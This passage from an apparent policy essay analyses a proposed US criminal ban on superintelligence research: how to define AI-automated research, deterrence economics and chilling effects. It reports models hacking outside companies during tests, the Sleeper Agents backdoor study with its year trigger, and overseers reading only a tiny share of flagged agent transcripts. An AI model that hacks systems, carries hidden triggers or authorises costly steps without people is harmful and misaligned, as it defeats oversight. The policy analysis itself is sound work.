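An average would also hide large differences in speed near the top of the scale. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does its share of the work almost instantly, automating 90% of the work makes the process ten times faster, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times faster. A statute with a 99% threshold would therefore allow much faster progress than one with a 90% threshold, even though the two figures look similar.

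Pistillo and colleagues divide the work more usefully into carrying out research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Decisions include setting the direction of the research and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run, the deployment of a model or a reduction in oversight. By their account, companies have handed most of the execution and much of the review to AI agents, but people still authorise the most important steps. A law could forbid companies to let an AI system authorise those steps. The rule would be narrow, and managers would know whether they were following it.

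But human approval can become a formality. According to the same report, the volume of AI-generated work pushes reviewers towards approving it without real scrutiny. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. A company could officially stay below AL5 by having an employee approve every proposal within seconds. To prevent this, the law would need to specify what the person must see before approving a step and protect their power to refuse.

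### Computing power and the speed of progress

Developers can calculate computing power before training starts. A standard language model needs roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter (a number that training adjusts) and each token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

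This model would fall under the pause in S. 5493, which starts at 10^25 operations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), a 2025 Senate bill, would not cover it because the bill defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

A computing threshold is clear, but it measures the size of a training run, not how the model is used. It could cover a large translation model and miss a smaller model built for AI research. The threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in two years. Automated research could speed up that decline, weakening the threshold faster just when lawmakers most needed it.

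The speed of progress is closer to what people fear about self-improving AI, but it is a poor basis for defining a crime. It is a property of a company rather than a model, and it becomes clear only afterwards. It also depends on more than automation, since a company that buys twice as many chips may progress faster without automating any more of its research.

Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If a criminal law used this threshold, "attributable to AI" would be the hardest part to prove, because the prosecutor would have to show how fast the company would have moved without AI. Speed would work better as a reason to inspect a company than as part of the definition of a crime.

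### Five cases

The table applies three tests a law could use if it aimed to stop AI from developing more capable AI without human control: the research trait from S. 5493, read broadly; a rule against AI-led work (AL4 or above), graded task by task; and a limit of 10^25 operations on any training run.

| Case | Capability | Activity | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer accepts AI-written training code | Wrongly catches the coding model, if it can also do research | Rightly allows it | Rightly allows it |
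| A university group runs automated architecture search on a few chips | May wrongly catch it | Wrongly catches it | Rightly allows it |
| A frontier model chooses and runs its own experiments | Rightly catches it | Rightly catches it | May catch the model's original training, but misses the experiments |
| AI automates safety research | Catches it; whether wrongly is disputed | Catches it; whether wrongly is disputed | Usually allows it |
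| A hobbyist holds an open-weight model that can do machine-learning research | Catches possession, wrongly in most cases | Allows it until the model starts leading research | Allows it, even if the model is dangerous |

In the engineer's case, the capability definition covers the model regardless of how the engineer uses it. Checking every line of the model's code before accepting it would not affect whether the model was legal. If the provider had to withdraw the model, engineers everywhere would lose a coding assistant because of research that other people might do with it.

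Architecture search is an older technique. A program proposes designs for a neural network, trains each one briefly and keeps the best. Because the program chooses and runs the experiments, a task-by-task activity rule would treat it much like a frontier model running a research programme. But a 30-day search on eight chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, performs only about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the limit. Only the computing rule clearly allows this work without a special exemption.

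The same rule fails with the frontier model, because research consists mostly of small experiments. A model could run a thousand of them at 10^21 operations each and use only a tenth of the limit in total. It would have done the research before it trained a successor large enough to trigger the rule.

Safety research is the hardest case. A ban on AI-led work would have stopped the Anthropic project in which agents studied how to supervise stronger models, even though the project's results might help people keep control of advanced AI. But an exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse, since better methods of supervising a model can also make it more capable. A more workable rule might let agents run the experiments but require a person's approval before anyone uses the results to train a frontier model.

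A law that defines the research by what a model can do would punish a hobbyist for possessing such a model, even if it sits unused on a disk. A law that defines the research by what people do with a model avoids this, but it does not stop a dangerous model from spreading before someone misuses it. A limit on computing power could apply to the company that trained the model, but not to people who download it later.

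Congress could combine the definitions by applying the law only to developers that train models above a computing threshold, and forbidding those developers to let AI systems authorise the development of a successor. The law would then not cover the engineer, the university group or the hobbyist. It would also miss a small company that found a way to build powerful AI with much less computing, so someone would have to keep revising the threshold.

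### Researchers' doubts about red lines

AI researchers disagree about whether governments should draw a line at all. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, how companies would respond, and what governments should do.

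Of the 25 participants, 20 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. Participants were split on regulatory red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed, but almost all favoured transparency-based measures.

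The interviews also suggest that a concrete red line might not match the real risk. Seventeen participants described a gradual progression, which Field and colleagues divide into stages: AI speeds up researchers' work, then does parts of it alone, and finally runs complete research cycles. This account includes no point at which the research suddenly goes from safe to dangerous.

The study shows how widely reasonable definitions of AI that automates AI research can differ. In its interviews, the term meant systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". An earlier definition cited in the study required a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Today's models clearly meet the looser definition, so the industry would already have crossed a red line based on it. Anthropic's measurements suggest that Claude does not yet meet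 the stricter one, but a red line based on that definition could come too late, since Pistillo and colleagues argue that companies could lose control of their research before AI runs all of it.

Field and colleagues also cite a statement by scientists meeting in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". This red line depends on human approval rather than on what the system can do, so it avoids the problem of deciding how capable is too capable. It leaves open whether a person must approve each improvement or could approve a year's worth in advance.

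The study is small, and its sample does not represent AI researchers in general. About one in seven of those invited agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, and the rest through papers or workshops on related subjects. People who already study self-improving AI may be more likely to consider it an urgent risk, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of wider opinion. The split over red lines is more informative, because even a group this worried about automated research did not agree on whether governments should draw one.

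### Whether S. 5493 would outlaw existing models

Reason argues that S. 5493 would outlaw frontier models already in use, relying on the sponsors' statement that current models can automate research. That statement is politically awkward but legally weak, because courts start with the words of a statute rather than a press release about it. Under the rule of lenity, they also resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

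On the strictest reading of "automate", a model must be able to carry out the whole research process, which no publicly known model can do. If automating a substantial part is enough, Claude probably qualifies, since it already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research. A prosecutor could also rely on "greatly accelerate". METR attributed most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement to AI, though Reason acknowledges that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

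The hacking trait gives Reason's claim firmer support. Some OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside companies during tests, so they have already displayed a listed trait unless the bill describes hacking much more narrowly than its sponsors do. Reason is therefore probably right about some leading models, even if courts read the research trait narrowly. The claim does not extend to all AI, because a spam filter or a simple chatbot has neither ability.

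The sponsors might reply that they want companies to fix these models, since the new department would supervise the removal of certain capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks. Research ability would be harder to remove without damaging the product. One frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development). A company might therefore have to make its coding assistant much worse at coding to comply with the law.

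### Why a criminal law has to be more precise

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. It must also set standards that keep police, prosecutors and juries from enforcing it arbitrarily. This rule is called the vagueness doctrine. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to show "credible and reliable" identification, because it let each officer decide what met that standard.

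A criminal law can use words that require judgement. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the US Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade, although businesses had to estimate what a jury would consider unreasonable. A phrase such as "greatly accelerate" is therefore not automatically too vague.

The phrase "could lead to" is more vulnerable. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court contrasted this with laws under which juries judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. Deciding whether an ability could lead to superintelligence would also involve speculation, since nobody has built a superintelligence or knows what would lead to one. Whether a particular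 model can run research is closer to an ordinary factual question, because it can be tested. Congress could make the law less vulnerable by dropping the phrase and making the six listed traits the whole definition.

A court might not strike the law down, because judges often save a vague statute by reading it narrowly. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a broad fraud law to bribes and kickbacks, and a court could similarly limit "automate" to full automation. A company that openly ran a closed loop would have a weak vagueness defence, because its conduct would fall within any sensible reading of the law. The defence would be stronger for a company whose researchers still chose the experiments while AI did most of the rest, but that company might have to wait for a prosecution to find out whether the law covered its work.

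A reporting duty needs less precision than a criminal ban. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness when the penalties are civil, because the consequences are less severe. It also accepts more vagueness in economic regulation, partly because businesses can ask a regulator what a rule means.

An overly broad definition also does more harm in a criminal law than in a reporting law. If a reporting law wrongly covers the university's architecture search, the group has to fill in an unnecessary form. Under a criminal law, the same mistake could send researchers to prison and lead others to abandon lawful work to avoid the risk. A reporting law can therefore use a low threshold and collect information about doubtful cases, while a criminal law has to leave many of them out.

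### Expert interpretation and delegation

Supporters of S. 5493 answer that laws do not need perfect definitions. According to Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries experts must interpret, and that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent.

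Drug law supports the argument about experts. The Federal Analogue Act covers chemicals that are structurally "substantially similar" to certain banned drugs, and chemists can disagree in court about what is similar enough. Dealers can still face up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in S. 5493. But in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the dealer knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue. This requirement reduces the problems caused by a vague definition more than the recklessness standard in S. 5493 would.

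Expert interpretation also works best when the experts broadly agree. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay on bills about AI consciousness, points out that legal definitions of death and intoxication rest on wide scientific agreement. By contrast, the news site Forkast, citing the journal Science, reports that experts cannot agree on what "superintelligence" means. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for automated research than for superintelligence, because experts could agree on a set of research tasks and observe whether a model completes them alone, even if they disagreed about what the result meant for the future.

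His warning about acting too late is a reason to set a limit early, but it doesn't justify a vague one. Drink-driving laws set a blood-alcohol limit that applies whether or not a driver has caused an accident. The limit doesn't perfectly separate safe drivers from dangerous ones, but drivers and police can test whether someone is over it. Congress could similarly set a cautious, specific limit for AI research.

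A law could also let an agency choose the limit. S. 2938 partly does this by letting the Energy Secretary propose a different definition of advanced AI from the one based on 10^26 operations, though Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket. Under S. 5493, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have an expert advisory board, so Congress could direct the department to specify which tests and scores count as automating research.

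The Supreme Court has allowed agencies to help define crimes. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily add new drugs to the list of controlled substances, because Congress had set limits on that power. Congress would have to explicitly delegate the task of defining the targeted research, because since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a law merely because the wording is ambiguous.

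An agency could update its tests as models changed and answer companies' questions before they started work. But federal rules often take a year or more to write, and Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew sharply within six months. Publishing a test would also let companies keep their models just below its threshold. An administration that opposed the ban could set the threshold so high that no model would reach it.

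Congress could avoid much of the notice problem by having the department decide case by case. The department would tell a company in writing that its system or research met the definition, and only continuing after that would be a crime, so nobody would go to prison for misjudging the meaning of "greatly accelerate". But a company could legally build and use a dangerous system until the department discovered it.

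## Whether prison terms would deter dangerous research

The main reason to threaten developers with prison is to stop them from starting dangerous research, because a conviction after a catastrophe would come too late. Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, when "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes", as Stan reports. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". These statements explain why the sponsors want a strict law, but not why it should use prison rather than very large fines. The economics of law enforcement supplies much of the missing argument:

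1. AI that escapes human control could do irreversible harm that costs more than any company owns, so the threat of lawsuits afterwards cannot deter a developer.
2. Fines may be so small beside the profit from being first that a company treats them as a cost of business.
3. Prison reaches the individuals who make the decision, and the company cannot serve the sentence for them.
4. A criminal law gives employees grounds to refuse an order, and it marks the research as wrong rather than merely expensive.

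Therefore, prison terms would deter dangerous research that lawsuits and fines would not.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the people involved think a conviction is reasonably likely and care more about avoiding one than about whatever draws them to the research.

### Harm larger than any company's assets

The sponsors' example of harm on this scale is a bioweapon developed with AI, which might kill tens of millions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The office says people have already used AI to create new viruses. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that value, ten million deaths would be a loss of $130 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

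No court could collect that sum from a developer. In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003), the economist Steven Shavell explains that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause will tend to take too many risks. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs that much or 130 times more. Shavell's *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985) gives this as a reason for punishments other than fines, since a fine cannot deter someone if it would have to exceed everything they own.

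But the government can fine a company for taking the risk, whether or not harm occurs. In Shavell's example, an act with a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm would bring a $100 fine, so the offender would need only $100 in assets to pay it. If a training run had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the $130 trillion loss, the equivalent fine would be $130 billion, which a trillion-dollar company could pay. The fine would exceed that company's assets only if the chance were above about 0.8%.

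The premise is therefore right about lawsuits but does not show that prison is necessary. Its supporters can reply that nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe well enough to set the right fine. Shavell acknowledges that a regulator needs more information to penalise a risk than to penalise harm that has already happened. Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ by more than a factor of ten, so a fine based on a low estimate could be far too small. Human extinction is even harder to cover with a fine, because no amount of money could compensate for it.

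### Fines as a cost of business

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 and reprinted in 1974, did much to found the economic study of deterrence. In Becker's model, a potential offender compares the gain from a crime with the punishment and the chance of receiving it. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will offend if

*g* > *p* × *s*

where *g* is the gain, *p* is the probability of punishment and *s* is its size. Becker generally preferred fines to prison, because a fine transfers money to the state, while prisons cost money to run and keep people from working.

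Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) provides a realistic figure for a fine. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme, and would fine those that refused, or that released a system without complying, at least $1 million a day.

Suppose another law imposed a fine of $1 million a day for forbidden research and a 20-year prison term for the people responsible. A developer expects to earn an extra $200 billion by being first and would break the law for a year. The company's founder would gain $4 billion, and the project's manager would gain $5 million. These gains and the chances of detection are invented. The calculation also favours the law by assuming that detection always leads to punishment and that judges always impose the full 20 years.

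| | 50% chance of detection | 5% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected fine | $182.5 million | $18.25 million |
| Developer's expected gain after the fine | $199.8 billion | $199.98 billion |
| Fine needed to deter the developer | More than $400 billion | More than $4 trillion |
| Expected time in prison for each person | 10 years | 1 year |
| Founder obeys if avoiding 20 years in prison is worth | More than $8 billion | More than $80 billion |
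| Manager obeys if avoiding 20 years in prison is worth | More than $10 million | More than $100 million |

The fine would not deter the developer even if detection were certain, because a full year of fines would total $365 million, less than 0.2% of the gain. If the chance of detection were 50%, Congress would have to set the fine at about $1.1 billion a day to deter the developer.

Congress could set a larger fine than $1 million a day. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for the practices it bans. For a developer with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $7 billion, still far too little to outweigh the gain in this example.

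Confiscating the gain would work better. If a developer that was caught also lost the entire $200 billion, its expected gain at a 50% chance of detection would fall to about $99.8 billion, and an additional fine of $200 billion would remove the incentive. At a 5% chance, the additional fine would have to be $3.8 trillion. The claim that companies can treat fines as a cost of business is therefore strong when violations are hard to detect, but much weaker when a regulator can find them quickly and take away the product.

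### Prison for the people who decide

In the example, the threat of prison would deter the manager much more than the founder. At a 50% chance of detection, the manager would go ahead only if 20 years of freedom were worth less than $10 million, or $500,000 a year. Few well-paid professionals would value their freedom so little, and many would refuse to go ahead even at a 5% chance. The founder stands to gain 800 times as much and might take the risk, although someone already rich may value another $4 billion far less than 20 years of freedom.

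A low chance of detection weakens the threat of prison as well as fines. If the chance is one in ten, a ten-year sentence amounts to an expected one year in prison, or six months if prosecutors win only half their cases. Whether that deters people depends partly on their attitude to risk. Shavell shows that cautious people fear a 20% chance of losing $1,000 more than a 40% chance of losing $500, although the average loss is the same. By that reasoning, a small chance of a very long sentence could be a strong deterrent.

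Doubling a prison term may not double its deterrent effect, however, as doubling a fine might. In 1999 Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, pointed out that the first years of a sentence may hurt most, since they include the disgrace and the loss of a career, and that people may care little about years in the distant future. For someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, doubling a sentence from 10 years to 20 makes it only about 39% worse, while doubling the chance of conviction doubles the expected punishment. The sponsors' 20-year maximum may therefore deter less than its length suggests.

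Prosecutors also have to convict the people responsible. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. They succeeded against Stewart Parnell, the head of a peanut company whose products caused a salmonella outbreak linked to nine deaths. Emails showed that he knew about the contamination, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. A frontier developer is more like Boeing, with thousands of employees and technical decisions spread among many teams, so prosecutors would find it hard to prove what any one executive knew.

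Shavell's *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (2014) considers incapacitation as well as deterrence. Incapacitation means preventing crimes by locking up the person who would commit them. It does some good however low the probability of punishment is, whereas deterrence may require a high probability. The argument for incapacitation works well for a burglar who acts alone but less well for AI research, because colleagues can continue with the same code and computers after a researcher goes to prison. Dissolving the company would disrupt the work more, unless a rival hired the staff and bought the models.

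The economic argument for prison is also a reason to use it sparingly. *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1987), also by Shavell, models a society in which prison is costly to impose. If courts had perfect information, the threat of prison would deter everyone it could deter, and nobody would be imprisoned. Because real courts make mistakes, some people would go to prison. A vague definition of forbidden research would lead to more of these mistakes and weaken the theoretical case for prison.

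### Employees who want to refuse

Some people at frontier developers might welcome a legal reason to refuse dangerous work. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports S. 5493, as saying "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the industry's current path. An employee with these views can already resign, but the company can hire a replacement. If the work were a crime, the replacement would also have a legal reason to refuse.

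In Texas, criminal penalties could help protect engineers who are fired for refusing to do prohibited AI research. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said his employer had fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water illegally. Texas employers could generally dismiss workers for any reason, but the Texas Supreme Court made a narrow exception for workers fired solely for refusing to commit an illegal act that carries criminal penalties. An engineer who refused to violate a civil rule on AI research might not have this protection.

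The argument is weaker in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The state's labour code already protects employees who refuse to help violate a statute or regulation, whether or not the violation is a crime. Congress could write the same protection into a civil law, which would give employees the clear rule and protection from dismissal they need without prison terms.

Criminal law may still carry a stronger moral message. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) explain in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* that laws can prevent offences by teaching people which conduct is unacceptable, and that people may be more likely to report conduct they know is illegal. That could matter a great deal in a laboratory where many researchers already have doubts. But a criminal law could also discourage engineers who had worked on the project from reporting it, because they feared prosecution themselves.

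The moral message also depends on what the law bans. Engineers could easily accept that it is wrong to switch off a required safeguard, but they would be less likely to feel that way about using a coding assistant with an ability on the bill's list. If a law made criminals of most people in a profession, its members would probably take it less seriously as a guide to right and wrong.

### Studies of street crime and corporate crime

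Research on ordinary crime gives limited support for long prison sentences as a deterrent. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more reliably than the severity of the punishment. The evidence on certainty comes largely from studies in which crime fell after police became more visible in places where it was common. A 2014 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that making long sentences longer adds little deterrence.

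Estimates of how much harsher penalties deter crime vary, as two studies show. The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary followed young offenders in Florida past their 18th birthdays, when they began to face the much harsher adult courts, and found that offending fell by only about 2%. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, which imposed 25 years to life for a third felony. They compared people who already had two strikes with people who had stood trial for two such crimes but received only one strike. Arrests were about 17% to 20% lower in the first group. Severe penalties can therefore deter people who know exactly what they face, but most of the crime continued even when offenders faced a possible life sentence.

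Corporate offenders might respond differently, since they have more to lose and more time to think. Simpson and colleagues reviewed 265 studies of legal measures against corporate crime, including experiments, surveys that asked people what they would do in hypothetical cases, and statistical comparisons of companies. They sorted the results into 40 categories by legal measure, study design and whether the study looked at individuals, companies or places. Only 19 categories had enough data to calculate an average effect.

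The results offer little support for a law that relies on punishment alone:

- Laws had a modest deterrent effect on companies and places, but only in studies that compared them at a single point in time. Such studies cannot easily show whether the law caused the difference.
- Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant.
- Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a consistent effect on individuals. The results for companies were contradictory and not significant.

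In some categories, offending was higher where the government had intervened. Less rigorous studies also tended to find stronger deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages.

Two years later, the same group published a narrower analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016), which combined 80 effect estimates from 58 studies. Among measures used on their own, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent, significant effect. The two analyses differ on whether regulatory policy affects companies or only individuals, so neither is a reliable guide to how much inspections would achieve. The finding on combinations is more useful here because it suggests that criminal penalties might work better alongside inspections than alone. John Braithwaite, a leading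 scholar of business regulation, wrote in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) that the 2016 analysis was diligent work on a tricky problem, but that the available studies had limits for most of its tests.

None of this research examined anything like a frontier AI laboratory, and some of the differences favour deterrence. Young street offenders often act on impulse, while a company takes months to plan a large training run and pays lawyers to read the relevant statute. A government could also watch a handful of developers closely, so the chance of detection might be much higher than for burglary or fraud. If it were, a moderate sentence could be enough to deter them.

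Most corporate crimes, such as pollution or price-fixing, happen many times, so a law that prevents half of them does a great deal of good. Deterring dangerous AI research is harder because a law against an irreversible catastrophe has to prevent nearly every serious violation. Suppose each of ten developers has a 10% chance of breaking the law in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 65%. If criminal penalties halved each developer's chance, a remarkable success by the standards of research on deterrence, the combined chance would still be 40%.

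### Developers who think they must go first

The economic model assumes that people break the law for personal gain. Some AI developers are motivated instead by the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Cappelletti reports that the prospect of China continuing while the United States slows down has been a central argument against sweeping restrictions. A developer who believes this may think that obeying the law would only hand the technology to a more dangerous rival.

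Even someone who is frightened of AI can have a consistent argument for breaking the law to build it. Suppose an executive thinks a rival is 90% likely to build a dangerous system, which would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The executive believes that their own company could build one first, stop the rival from doing so, and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 5%. Standing aside seems to leave a 9% risk, so breaking the law looks safer. Someone who sincerely believed this might accept a prison term to save millions of lives, and a longer sentence would do little to change their mind.

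But the law would also apply to American rivals. If it reduced the rival's chance of building the system from 90% to 30%, the risk from standing aside would fall to 3%, and the same executive would have a moral reason to obey. Some industry leaders have stated roughly this position. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March 2026 press release from Sanders's office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. It also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. For leaders who mean this, the law's main value would be the assurance that others were obeying it. A licensing system could offer the same assurance without prison terms if companies trusted the regulator to enforce it.

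An American criminal law cannot offer much assurance about China. The sponsors accept that they need foreign cooperation, and S. 5493 would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could do something similar now. Until such an agreement existed, anyone who believed a foreign rival would go ahead would still have a reason to break the law.

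An executive who is willing to go to prison still needs engineers, investors and suppliers of chips and electricity for a large training run, and most of them are not willing to go to prison. In the worked example, the manager was far easier to deter than the founder. If enough managers and engineers refused to take part, even a founder with strong convictions could not carry out the project. This may be the most plausible way for prison terms to prevent dangerous research at a large company.

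The threat of prison would become less effective as AI took over more of the work. If a project needs 500 engineers, the threat could deter any of them, and any of them might report the project. If AI agents could do most of the work, a founder might need only a few trusted colleagues, and the threat would have no obvious effect on the agents.

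## What criminal penalties do to research and free inquiry

A prison term that deters people from dangerous research may also deter them from research that is legal and useful. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The chilling-effect objection to S. 5493 is that researchers cannot tell exactly where the ban begins and could go to prison for guessing wrong, so they will give up lawful work near the boundary, including work on making AI safe.

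Such a law could deter lawful safety researchers before it deters the people it targets. Suppose the project manager who stood to gain $5 million from forbidden research would pay $10 million to avoid 20 years in prison. The manager would go ahead unless the chance of conviction was above 50%. A university researcher might gain $50,000, in pay and reputation, from a lawful safety project. If this researcher feared prison just as much, a 0.5% chance of a mistaken conviction would be enough to make them drop it. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, because a safety researcher bears all of the risk while most of the benefit usually goes to the public.

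Some safety research would fall within the ban itself. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so they can study how to detect and correct the misbehavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A model trained in a similar way to get around restrictions would have one of the traits that S. 5493 lists. Even a more clearly drafted ban would cover the researcher who built it unless Congress wrote an exemption.

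Supporters of the bill can reply that they want some chilling effect. If a mistake could be irreversible, it may be worth losing some harmless research to keep people well clear of dangerous work. That is a fair answer if the losses are small and fall mainly on work that adds to the danger, but not if the law drives out the people studying how to reduce it.

### Two critics of the ban

The bill's first prominent critics did not mention prison. On September 3, 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He thought a "permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" was too broad and certain to leave the United States behind. He also called the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure what AI can do.

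Marcus nevertheless accepts much of what the sponsors want. He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary. Instead of the ban, he recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre's rule would let companies develop systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after they had shown a capable independent authority that they could keep those systems under control.

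Aguirre's rule would still forbid the research by default, but unlike a permanent ban, it would let a company earn permission, which would give the company a reason to invest in safety research. Marcus is therefore arguing for a form of licensing, and Congress could back a licensing law with prison terms.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects more of the proposal. In a statement for ITIF (2026), its president, Daniel Castro, argued that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits because of largely speculative risks, while China carried on. He added that safety research and testing should proceed alongside the development of more capable systems. That second point comes closest to the chilling-effect argument, since some safety methods can be tested properly only on the most capable models. But researchers still have much to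 learn from existing models, and a pause on larger training runs would leave them free to study those, though the ban on precursor traits might not.

Both critics were responding to an announcement. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the legislation "forthcoming" that day, and the sponsors introduced it almost three weeks later. The critics' objections would apply equally to a ban enforced only by fines. Evidence about criminal penalties has to come from fields where certain research is already a crime.

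### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group used a false letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes, then ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. No law barred him from acquiring the bacteria, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the case in a review of the rules that followed. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and co-chaired the committee that designed the first of those rules, so he is well informed but not neutral.

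Congress began regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, the Patriot Act made it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification, such as "bona fide research", with a penalty of up to 10 years in prison. A 2002 law required laboratories to register if they held any "select agent" (a pathogen or toxin on a government list) and required background checks for people with access.

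In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of how the new laws had affected research on anthrax and Ebola. They counted papers, authors and collaborations between institutions before and after 2002, and calculated the number of papers per dollar of research funding. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws did not cover.

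The total amount of research grew. Scientists published more papers each year, new researchers entered both fields, and the networks of collaborating institutions expanded. But government funding had also risen sharply after the attacks, and each dollar produced much less. Morse gives the figures in the first two columns, from which we can work out the change in cost:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, compared with before |
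|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Costs also rose for *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures may overstate the laws' effect because, as Morse points out, the study did not account for the kind of research involved or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment animal experiments.

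Much of the extra cost seems to have come from administration. Some scientists told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took and that research money was going to guards and security cameras, according to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said she had waited about a month for access to her laboratory in 1998, while new staff waited six to nine months. A licensing system backed only by fines could have caused the same delays, so the study's most striking result is better evidence about the burden of regulation than about the fear of prison.

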